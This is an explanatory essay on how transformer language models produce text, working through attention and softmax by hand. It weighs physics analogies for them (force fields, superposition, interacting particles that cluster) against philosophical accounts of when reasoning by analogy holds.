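# Physics analogies for language models and what they show about understanding

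## How a language model produces text, and where physics is brought in

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with further training for conversation. The computation consists of vectors, matrices and probabilities, which are also everyday tools of physics, and people who explain it often borrow physical terms. For example, they describe the influence of words on one another as a force field and the choice of a word as a measurement. Di Luo, a physicist at Tsinghua University, points out that physics has long supplied AI with ideas from symmetry, statistical mechanics and quantum theory, and that AI systems are now complex enough for physicists to study as objects in their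 own right.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Most language models since have kept only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the decoder's equations in full. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compares models from 2024 and 2025 with GPT-2, from 2019, and finds them surprisingly similar in structure.

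### From the prompt to a hidden state

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt "the river bank", for example, might become three tokens, one for each word. The program then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Training adjusts the numbers in this table, and in every matrix mentioned below, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text.

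Real embeddings hold thousands of numbers, but with invented embeddings of two numbers each, the whole computation fits on a page. Let the first number stand for landscape and the second for money, so that "the" is (0, 0), "river" is (2, 0) and the ambiguous "bank" is (1, 1). In a real model, the individual numbers need not mean anything by themselves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating all the vectors inside a transformer, and the matrices along with them, would not change what it does. The example leaves out word order, which Vaswani and colleagues represented by adding a position-dependent vector to each embedding. It also leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vectors that modern models apply before each step.

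The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two steps. The first is attention, which carries information from one position to another. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into three new ones, a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

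where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Softmax turns each row of these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values.

In this example, the learned matrices leave the keys and values equal to the embeddings and turn (1, 1), the embedding at the position of "bank", into the query (2, 0).

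| Token | Key and value | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| river | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |

The weighted average of the three values is about (1.7, 0.2). The layer adds this to the vector already there, so "bank" goes from (1, 1) to (2.7, 1.2). Much of the increase in its landscape component comes from "river". "River" receives nothing from "bank", because a language model masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

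Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d to keep them moderate. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d. For vectors of length 128, that is about 11, and softmax gives a score that is 11 higher than another roughly 60,000 times the weight. They suspected that when scores are this far apart, softmax responds too weakly to small changes for training to work well.

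A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. A second head at "bank" might put nearly all its weight on "the" and add the information that the noun is definite. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads because a single head averages everything into one result, which blurs different kinds of information together. They joined the eight results end to end and multiplied them by one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so the heads work independently.

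The second step in a layer, the feed-forward step, treats each position separately, whereas attention heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this division formally. In the original design, the feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the vector it started with. In the example, suppose a single unit computes landscape minus money, 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5. Because the result is positive, the unit adds 1.5 × (0.2, −0.6), or (0.3, −0.9), which changes "bank" to (3.0, 0.3). If money had been the larger number, the unit would have produced zero and left the vector unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation of this step as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when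 a pattern is present.

A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each step adds to that vector, so the hidden state is the original embedding plus all updates so far.

A single layer with one head and one unit can be followed by hand, but real models are far larger. The decoder of Vaswani and colleagues had 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 64 query heads per attention layer and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. The formula above is still the standard account of attention, but it no longer describes every layer of a leading model. Solar Open 2 mixes standard attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes less compute. Such mixtures are now common. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in the Chinese model Kimi K3.1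 Pro use a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, and in the other 24 each query draws on at most 2,048 selected positions. The stack of layers has also become less regular. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model, GLM-5.4, that sends its vectors through 28 of its 78 layers twice.

### From the hidden state to the next token

After the last layer, the model needs only the hidden state at the final position, here (3.0, 0.3) for "bank". A last matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the hidden state is the token's logit, its raw score. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line: normalize the final hidden state, multiply by this matrix, apply softmax. Written out for logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

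pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Let the example's vocabulary offer three continuations, "flooded" with the vector (1, 0), "closed" with (0.5, 1) and "lent" with (0, 1).

| Candidate | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| flooded | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.73 |
| closed | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.22 |
| lent | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.05 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The logit for "flooded" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "closed", so "flooded" is exp(1.2), or about 3.3, times as probable. The formula has the same form as a law from the physics of heat, but in the program it is just arithmetic.

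Without the layer, the vector for "bank" would still be (1, 1), the logits would be 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and "closed" would lead with 45%. Elhage and colleagues analyse this case, a transformer with no layers. Information cannot move between positions in such a model, so it can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The model's computation ends with the probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. In sampling, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.73 selects "flooded", one above 0.73 and up to 0.95 selects "closed", and anything higher selects "lent", so a draw of 0.81 gives "closed". The number usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Greedy decoding instead always picks the token with the highest logit.

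Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one fixed prompt through the model Qwen3-8B, with greedy decoding, in five different batches (groups of requests that a server processes together). In a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the output first differed from the run-alone version at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 copies, and a mixed batch of 128, showed no difference. This single test shows that outputs can diverge, but not how often they do. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round intermediate results, and changing the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which shifts the logits very slightly. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one ranks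 first. Fixing the seed does not remove these differences, because they don't come from the random draw.

After choosing a token, the program appends it to the text and repeats the process. If it chose "flooded", the input becomes "the river bank flooded", the layers compute a hidden state for the new last position, and softmax gives new probabilities for the next token. The loop runs until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit. It never revises an earlier token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "again" has probability 0.4 after "flooded", then "flooded again" has probability 0.73 × 0.4, or about 0.29.

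### Wang's four comparisons

*Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"* (Wang, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Modern Physics D* in January 2025, collects many of the popular physical comparisons. Yu Wang is an astrophysicist at Sapienza University of Rome and the research network ICRANet. The article follows an earlier study in which Wang and colleagues trained a GPT model further on astronomical data. That model classified objects from their spectra with 82% accuracy and, on simulated data, identified the direction of a black hole's spin correctly every time. These results led Wang to ask whether a machine could in principle understand, which Wang describes as "deducing the generative principles of data through data analysis". The article divides understanding into intuition and causality, and considers three technologies that might lead to it: the transformer,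 step-by-step reasoning in text, and the processing of images and other data alongside words.

The physical comparisons come at the end of the account of attention and take up two paragraphs.

| Physics term | Part of the model | Wang's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force field | Attention weight matrices | Equations of physics use precise parameters to fix the strength and direction of interactions between objects; the matrices encode relationships between words, and their direction, in numbers |
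| Solution of an equation under initial conditions | The generated text | A solution gives a system's evolution and final state; the model generates words step by step, under the constraints of the input and the attention weight matrices |
| Quantum superposition | Several attention heads | A particle can be in several states at once; the heads give each word several "states" or "views", which capture different linguistic features at the same time |
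| Measurement and collapse | Final output | Measurement leaves a single state; the final output consolidates the views into a single word vector, and the model samples its text from a probability distribution |

Wang presents these as resemblances, writing of "intriguing parallels" and putting the word "solution" in quotation marks. Wang does not derive any of the four mathematically or test them.

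Wang also does not argue from these comparisons that language models understand. In the next paragraph, Wang concedes that the transformer "does not inherently perform reasoning or understanding", which Wang regards as central to physics, but hopes that combining many such units in large networks with many layers may give rise to properties that resemble logic and causality. Wang compares this to the way high-level behaviour emerges from simple interacting parts in complex systems such as the brain.

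Wang concludes that AI could reach human-level understanding and even surpass it, but likens present systems to an infant in a cradle. They need large amounts of data, whereas a person can learn from a single event, and they lack self-awareness and cannot recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Wang also faults existing machines for lacking true randomness, which Wang credits for the human brain's creativity and flexibility.

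Each of the four comparisons in the table raises two questions. The first is whether the part of the model behaves like the physical thing beside it, and in which respects. The second is whether the comparison, if accurate, would make it any more or less likely that a language model understands what it writes. These questions are separate, because an exact match between two equations may have no bearing on understanding, and a model might understand a great deal even if every physical comparison made about it were wrong.

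## Analogy: shared equations and shared causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, defines an analogy as a comparison between two objects or systems that highlights ways in which people think they are similar. An analogy applies a description of one system, the source, to another, the target. In Wang's comparisons, physics is the source and the language model is the target. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. An argument from analogy starts from known similarities and concludes that the target plausibly shares a further feature of the source.

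In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse built on work by the economist John Maynard Keynes to distinguish three parts of an analogy. The positive analogy is what source and target are known to have in common, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have, and researchers' predictions and mistakes both come from it. For example, sound echoes, light reflects, and both travel as waves, which are part of the positive analogy between them. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound needs a medium such as air, but they did not know whether light needs one, so the medium was part of the neutral analogy. Many inferred that light had a medium too, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity, and the medium is now part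 of the negative analogy. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, counts the inference to the ether among the failures of reasoning by analogy.

You cannot judge how far to trust such a prediction by counting similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example by the philosopher Peter Achinstein about swans and line segments. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as congruence among line segments. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

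### A spring and a circuit

A shared structure can also support exact predictions. Suppose that a mass m slides without friction on a table and that a spring connects it to a wall. At a distance x from its resting position, the spring pulls the mass back with a force kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. Force equals mass times acceleration, so, with x″ for the acceleration,

m x″ + k x = 0

Now connect a charged capacitor to a coil of wire. A capacitor consists of two metal plates that hold opposite charges. When it holds a charge q, the voltage across it is q/C, where C is its capacitance. A coil opposes changes in the current, and the voltage across it is its inductance L times the rate at which the current changes. Since current is itself the rate at which charge changes, the coil's voltage is L q″. The voltages around the loop add up to zero:

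L q″ + q/C = 0

The two equations have the same form, and their terms match one by one.

| Mass on a spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Displacement x | Charge q |
| Velocity | Current |
| Mass m | Inductance L |
| Stiffness k | 1/C |
| Energy of motion, ½mv² | Energy in the coil, ½LI² |
| Energy in the stretched spring, ½kx² | Energy in the capacitor, q²/2C |

Solving the first equation also solves the second. If the mass starts from rest, its position follows x = A cos(ωt), with ω = √(k/m). For a mass of 0.5 kilograms and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, ω is √400, or 20 per second, and a full swing takes 2π/20, about 0.31 seconds. In the circuit, ω = 1/√(LC). A coil of 0.5 henries and a capacitor of 0.005 farads also give 20 per second, so the charge takes about 0.31 seconds to flow back and forth.

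Friction makes the transfer more useful. If a friction force of c times the velocity acts on the mass and the circuit has a resistor R, the equations gain the matching terms c x′ and R q′. Textbooks show that the mass creeps back to rest without oscillating once c reaches 2√(mk), here 20 kilograms per second. Replacing m with L and k with 1/C gives 2√(L/C), or 20 ohms. An engineer who knows only springs can therefore predict that the capacitor will discharge without its charge reversing sign if the circuit has a resistance of 20 ohms or more.

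But the causes are different. A stretched spring pulls back because its atoms have moved out of their preferred positions, whereas charge flows back from the capacitor because opposite charges attract and like charges repel. The engineer therefore can't infer anything about the circuit from facts about springs that depend on the metal. For example, repeated bending can crack a spring, but it does not follow that repeated charging will crack a capacitor.

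Either the capacitor or the coil can correspond to the spring, depending on how the circuit's equation is written. In terms of the capacitor's voltage V, the circuit without the resistor obeys C V″ + V/L = 0. The capacitance now takes the place of the mass, and the coil takes the place of the spring. Both ways of matching the parts give the same period, so measuring the period cannot show which part corresponds to the spring.

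Hesse calls this kind of likeness a formal analogy, meaning that both systems are interpretations of the same formal theory. In a material analogy, the properties themselves are alike, as with an echo and a reflection. Hesse meant properties that people can observe before they have a theory, and held that any acceptable argument from analogy in science must include some similarities of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "material analogy" also has a broader sense, which covers any similarity rooted in factual knowledge of the two systems, including similar causes. The spring and the circuit obey the same equation through different causes. Two steel springs of different sizes have both a formal and a material analogy, because the same behaviour of steel makes them both obey the equation.

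### Maxwell's imaginary fluid

James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (1856), defined a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another" that makes each illustrate the other. Maxwell wanted a way to think about electricity and magnetism, whose laws did not yet form one theory. He thought that people who work only with formulas lose sight of the phenomena, while people who adopt a physical hypothesis see the phenomena only through it and may overlook facts that don't fit. An analogy would give them a clear physical picture without committing them to a theory.

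Maxwell's main example was heat and gravity. Heat that spreads steadily from a small source through a uniform material crosses every sphere around that source. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the flow through each unit of area falls off as 1/r², as does the gravitational pull of a small heavy body. Heat flow therefore corresponds to gravitational pull, and temperature to gravitational potential. Maxwell wrote that these substitutions turn the solution of a problem about attraction into the solution of a problem about heat. Yet physicists of the time thought that heat passes between neighbouring parts of a material, whereas gravity acts between distant bodies. Maxwell pointed out that nobody could distinguish the two using the formulas alone.

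Maxwell also described an analogy that people had long mistaken for an explanation of refraction. Light changes direction when it passes from one medium to another, just as a particle would if strong forces acted on it in a narrow space at the boundary. The analogy holds for the direction of the motion but not for its speed. By Maxwell's time physicists no longer took it as the explanation, but they could still use it to solve certain problems "without danger, as an artificial method".

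Maxwell modeled electric and magnetic forces by imagining an incompressible fluid flowing through tubes that fill all of space. The direction and speed of the flow represent the direction and strength of the force. The fluid speeds up where a tube narrows, so the force is stronger there. Unlike a real fluid, it appears at some points and vanishes at others. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, Maxwell warned that it was "merely a collection of imaginary properties" that helped people grasp certain theorems, and not even a hypothetical fluid. The word "fluid" could mislead only readers who forgot this and, for example, wondered what the fluid weighs. Maxwell expected a physical explanation only from a later theory based on experiments.

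### When a conclusion carries over

Hesse also required that the known similarities be causally related to the feature that the argument transfers, and that no essential property of the source belong to the negative analogy. The history of heat shows why she wanted the second condition. Heat seemed to flow like a fluid from hot bodies to cold ones, and this comparison greatly influenced the theory of heat conduction. It also led people to think that heat, like a fluid, is never created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse considered the analogy no longer acceptable.

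Bartha considers this too strict, because the essential properties depend on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The fluid picture of heat gives the right temperatures for an iron bar that is hot at one end, because hardly any of the heat turns into work, but it fails for a steam engine, which turns heat into work.

Bartha's own proposal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be transferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that no known difference rules it out. The prediction of 20 ohms passes because the connection in the spring is a proof that uses only the equation of motion, and the circuit obeys an equation of the same form. The prediction that the capacitor will crack fails because the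 connection between bending and cracking depends on the metal of the spring, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that any general conditions can separate good arguments from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton compares two inferences of the same form. People conclude from "some men are mortal" that all men are mortal, but nobody concludes from "some men are Greeks" that all men are Greeks. The difference comes from a biological fact. Norton holds that arguments from analogy work in the same way. Each is licensed by a particular fact about the systems involved, which Norton calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain peaks. The fact of analogy was that straight rays of sunlight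 cast shadows on the moon as they do on the earth. Overall resemblance between the two bodies hardly mattered. Galileo could instead have compared the moon to a head turning in the light of a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

If Norton is right, people should judge an analogy by investigating the fact behind it. Norton's *Analogy* (2011), an earlier version of the chapter, shows physicists doing this with the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus. Surface tension holds a drop of liquid together, and in the 1930s physicists supposed that something similar holds a nucleus together while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. The model implies that a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total is stable only if Z²/A is below about 42. Uranium-238 has 92 protons, which gives about 36, so it should be close to splitting. Physicists regard this result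 as a great success, but the model also puts the energy levels of nuclei too far apart. In a standard textbook, Blatt and Weisskopf list similarities and differences between nucleus and drop, but they judge the model by comparing its predictions with measurements.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule but objects that Norton's account covers only some cases. It covers Galileo's, because he already knew how light casts shadows, but researchers are often still trying to find out what the fact of analogy is. In the nineteenth century, George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that the light of glowing hydrogen might resemble the sound of a tuning fork or a vibrating string. If so, the frequencies of the light should be in whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and the approach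 failed. Bartha still thinks the idea was reasonable to test, whereas Norton's theory gives no warrant for it.

The disagreement matters less for language models than it did for atoms in the nineteenth century. People wrote the equations of the transformer, so they can often check directly whether it obeys a given equation from physics. They know much less about what the trained matrices do, so an analogy may still be useful there as a guess, as long as someone tests it.

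### Mathematics that travels

Hesse had a low opinion of purely formal analogies. For example, Mathieu's equation describes both an elliptical membrane and an acrobat's balance, but Hesse called this analogy "useless for prediction" because the corresponding terms are not similar. That seems too strong, since charge is nothing like distance and the prediction of 20 ohms still holds. Norton objects that Hesse's view disparages the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrostatics, whose fields obey the same law apart from a sign. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley used this analogy to propose that electric force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance. The argument was that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density.

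The renormalization group, a set of methods in modern physics, is a harder case for Hesse. Physicists developed it by moving mathematics back and forth between statistical mechanics, which deals with large numbers of particles, and quantum field theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Doreen Fraser finds substantial physical differences between the two subjects and concludes that the physicists' reasoning relied entirely on formal analogies.

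Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers, also philosophers of science, have studied how mathematics moves between fields. They argue that researchers carry over a model template, which is a mathematical structure together with a general idea of the kind of phenomenon it suits. One of their examples is the Ising model of a magnet, in which many tiny magnets each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Its equations come with the idea that simple interactions between parts can produce order in the whole. This idea has led researchers to use such models in fields far from magnetism, including neural networks, where John Hopfield replaced the tiny magnets with simplified neurons.

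The justification for using a model template in one field does not automatically apply in another. In *Model templates within and between disciplines* (2016), Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that the renormalization group justifies applying the Ising model to different physical systems, because it explains why systems with very different details behave alike. Social and economic systems have no such theory, so the model may offer only limited insight into them. Researchers who use the model in a new field have to test whether it works there.

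### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests for any comparison between a language model and a physical system.

1. **What corresponds to what?** Every quantity in the physics that the comparison relies on needs a definite counterpart in the model, such as a particular vector or score. If several assignments work equally well, as with the capacitor, the equation gives no reason to say that a part of the model really is its physical counterpart.

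2. **Which equation do both systems obey?** Someone should be able to write it down and derive it separately for each system, as with the spring and the circuit. Without a common equation there is no formal analogy, and the comparison has to rest on similar properties or causes.

3. **Which consequences that matter in physics fail?** Every analogy fails somewhere, so a list of differences is not an objection by itself. A difference does damage when the conclusion depends on it. That heat can turn into work ruins the fluid picture for a steam engine but hardly affects it for an iron bar.

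4. **What new prediction results?** The prediction should concern something that nobody used in setting up the comparison, and a measurement should be able to prove it wrong. The tuning-fork theory of hydrogen passes this test, even though its prediction turned out to be false. Giving a known step of the program a name from physics does not.

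## Force field: attention as a pull between words

In physics, a force is a push or a pull that changes an object's velocity, as the spring's pull changes the velocity of the mass. Without a force the velocity stays the same, which is why a puck keeps sliding across the ice after it leaves the stick. A force field gives the force that would act on an object at each point in space. Some force fields have a potential, which is a number for every point, like the height of a hillside. The force then points in the direction the potential falls most steeply, and it is stronger where the slope is steeper. Forces are also mutual, by Newton's third law. The earth pulls on a falling apple, and the apple pulls on the earth just as hard in the opposite direction.

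Wang likened the attention weight matrices to a force field without giving an equation, but mathematicians had already written one down.

### Hidden states as particles

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt as a group of particles that move under one another's influence. Each particle is the hidden state at one position. A transformer layer adds an update to every hidden state. If there are many layers and each update is small, the hidden states move almost smoothly, and the layer number serves as time. Real models also rescale their vectors at each layer, which the paper simplifies by giving every vector a length of 1. The particles therefore move on the surface of a sphere, in a space with as many dimensions as a hidden state has numbers.

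For hidden states x₁ to xₙ, the equation of motion is

dxᵢ/dt = P[ (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxⱼ) Vxⱼ ]

Most of this is the attention formula, except that Q, K and V stand for the learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Zᵢ is the sum that softmax divides by. At β = 0, softmax gives all positions the same weight, and as β grows, more of the weight goes to the position with the highest score. Physicists would call 1/β a temperature. P removes the part of the average that points straight into or out of the sphere, by turning a vector y into y − (xᵢ·y)xᵢ. The remainder is the hidden state's velocity along the surface.

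Suppose Q, K and V leave every vector unchanged, β is 1, and two hidden states start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the second. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the weighted average is (0.73, 0.27). P removes the 0.73 component, which points straight out of the circle, and leaves a velocity of (0, 0.27). The first hidden state therefore moves towards the second. By symmetry, the second moves towards the first at the same speed, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero.

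### Why the particles cluster

Larger groups of hidden states also converge to a single point, for any β and almost every starting arrangement, if each vector has at least three numbers and the matrices still leave the vectors unchanged. The exceptions, such as two points exactly opposite each other, have probability zero. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) traces this theorem to research on synchronization.

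Geshkovski and colleagues also proved a version for arbitrary Q and K, provided that V leaves vectors unchanged and all the points start in the same half of the sphere. The proof follows the point that is least far along the direction through the middle of that half. Its velocity is a mixture of pulls towards the other points. None of them is further back, so this point cannot move back, and the whole group draws together. The proof requires only that all the weights are positive, so it works even if two hidden states pull on each other with unequal strength.

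Both theorems are about what happens after infinite time, but real models have only dozens of layers, so the intermediate stages may matter more. Rigollet describes results for large β in which well-separated groups of points first contract into tight clusters, in a time proportional to β. The clusters stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β, then merge, starting with the closest pair. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues found two lasting clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9.

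For special choices of matrices, the motion also climbs an energy function. When Q, K and V leave vectors unchanged, this function is

E = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

E is about 3.7 when the two hidden states are at right angles and rises to 5.4 as they merge. −E is a potential that the system moves down, much like the energy of the spins, or tiny magnets, in a piece of iron. Geshkovski and colleagues show that a similar function exists whenever the matrix QᵀK is symmetric (equal to its mirror image across the diagonal) and V equals QᵀK. One matrix then determines both how strongly the hidden states interact and which way they move. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) studies the effects of this matrix.

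Clustering is not a sign of understanding. The first theorem holds even for matrices that leave every vector unchanged, which contain nothing learned from text. Complete clustering would even be harmful, because every position would hold the same vector and the differences between the words would be lost. Rigollet similarly considers several separate clusters desirable because they let the model represent more.

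### From the simplified model to real ones

The particle model has no feed-forward step and no mask, and the theorems above assume a single attention head with the same matrices in every layer. As evidence that clustering still occurs in a trained transformer, Geshkovski and colleagues measured the dot products between hidden states in ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same matrices in all its layers. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, more and more of the dot products approached 1 in later layers. This fits the theory, but the test used only one paragraph and a model chosen because it resembles the equations. ALBERT also has no mask and does not write text one token at a time.

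*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumptions of such work unrealistic and allows more general matrices. It omits layer normalization, so hidden states can shrink to zero or grow without limit, and it derives conditions on the matrices for each outcome. For example, if the scores are plain dot products and V reverses every vector, each layer subtracts a weighted average instead of adding it, and all the hidden states shrink to zero. Pham and colleagues then trained 24-layer language models with matrices that met the different conditions. After they removed layer normalization and the feed-forward steps, the hidden states shrank or grew as predicted. With the same parts removed from GPT-2, its hidden states grew. In a complete model, hidden states in the later layers still moved in groups,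 and the shrinking case was associated with worse performance. The particle picture does yield predictions, but they match most closely in models with parts removed.

Randomness can change where the particles end up. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) drew a new random V for each layer, as programmers do before training starts. They proved that two hidden states then end either together or at opposite points of the sphere. For vectors of d numbers, they can end at opposite points only if cosh(2β) is greater than d − 2, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which grows exponentially. So β must exceed about 0.66 for vectors of 4 numbers and about 4.5 for vectors of 4,096. Simulations with 40,000 runs per setting showed a sharp change near the predicted values. Opposite pairs also appeared in simulations with more than two hidden states, but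 there is no proof yet for that case.

Training changes these random matrices, so the result describes an untrained network. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) has the same limitation where it treats the feed-forward steps as noise, and it notes that trained weights are not random.

The number of particles also matters. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate hidden states with a continuous cloud of infinitely many. For small β, the cloud contracts exponentially fast to one point unless its starting average is exactly zero. But at β = 100, they found an arrangement that stays unchanged and is not a single cluster.

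Multiple heads make the energy argument harder. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) explains that heads can interfere with one another even if they work on separate parts of the vectors, because P mixes their contributions. The energy that rises with one head therefore may not rise with several. Altafini's *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) covers several heads and uses separate layers instead of continuous time, but its theorem assumes that the matrix combining the heads is symmetric.

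The particle model has been most useful for design questions. With a fixed β, each attention weight approaches 1/n as the prompt length n grows, so attention averages over everything and the hidden states become alike. Rigollet instead lets β grow as γ log n, where γ is a constant. If every pair of hidden states has a dot product of 0.5, the critical value of γ is 2. Below that value, a single layer makes all its outputs point in the same direction as n grows, while above it, each hidden state puts nearly all the weight on itself and receives little information from the others. This helps explain why several systems for long prompts, including Qwen, scale their scores with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

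Rigollet also finds that the difference between hidden states shrinks like e^(−2t) when they are normalized after attention, but only like 1/t² when they are normalized before it. This agrees with engineers' experience that normalizing first makes better use of many layers.

### Where the pull differs from a force

The equation gives each hidden state a velocity, whereas a force gives an acceleration. The comparison to forces still works if hidden states have no inertia. An object of mass m pulled by a force F through a liquid with drag c obeys m x″ + c x′ = F. If the liquid is thick and the object light, the first term is negligible, which leaves x′ = F/c, so the force sets the velocity. A hidden state in the particle model moves only while something pulls it, like a bead in honey. *SympFormer* (2026) describes attention blocks with inertia added, which ordinary attention lacks.

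Newton's third law is a bigger problem, because two words need not pull on each other equally. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so QᵀK need not be symmetric. Suppose QᵀK is W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], written row by row, and take x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The score that x₁ gives x₂ is x₁ᵀWx₂ = 1, but the score that x₂ gives x₁ is x₂ᵀWx₁ = 0. If attention used the raw scores as weights, x₂ would pull on x₁, but x₁ would not pull on x₂. Softmax makes the difference smaller, because a score of zero still gets some weight. With β = 1, x₁ gives x₂ a weight of 0.73, while x₂ gives x₁ 0.5.

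Softmax alone can also make the weights unequal. Suppose again that the matrices leave vectors unchanged, with β = 1, one hidden state at (1, 0) and two at (0, 1). The lone hidden state gives each of the others a weight of 0.21, but each of them gives it only 0.16 because they give more weight to each other. The third law still holds here if we treat each hidden state like the bead in honey, with exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) as the strength of the force and Zᵢ as the drag on hidden state i. The forces are then equal and only the drag differs. This requires symmetric scores, so it doesn't work for the example with W.

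The value matrix can rule out a potential. Let V be the matrix W, and consider the first token in a prompt, which can only give weight to itself. Without normalization, attention changes a hidden state at (x, y) by

F(x, y) = (y, 0)

We can check whether this field has a potential by calculating the work it does, which is the force along the direction of travel added up over the whole path. In a field with a potential, the work equals the drop in potential from start to finish, so it must be zero for a round trip. On an anticlockwise trip around the unit circle, the path runs left on the upper half, where the field points right, and runs right on the lower half, where the field points left. The field opposes the motion everywhere except at the two points where it vanishes, so the total work is −π and the field has no potential. The symmetric matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]] would give the field (y,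 x), which does no work on a round trip and has the potential −xy.

Some physical forces, such as friction, have no potential either, so attention could still be like a force. But arguments about energy then apply only to special matrices. The clustering theorem for arbitrary Q and K still holds, because its proof doesn't rely on an energy argument.

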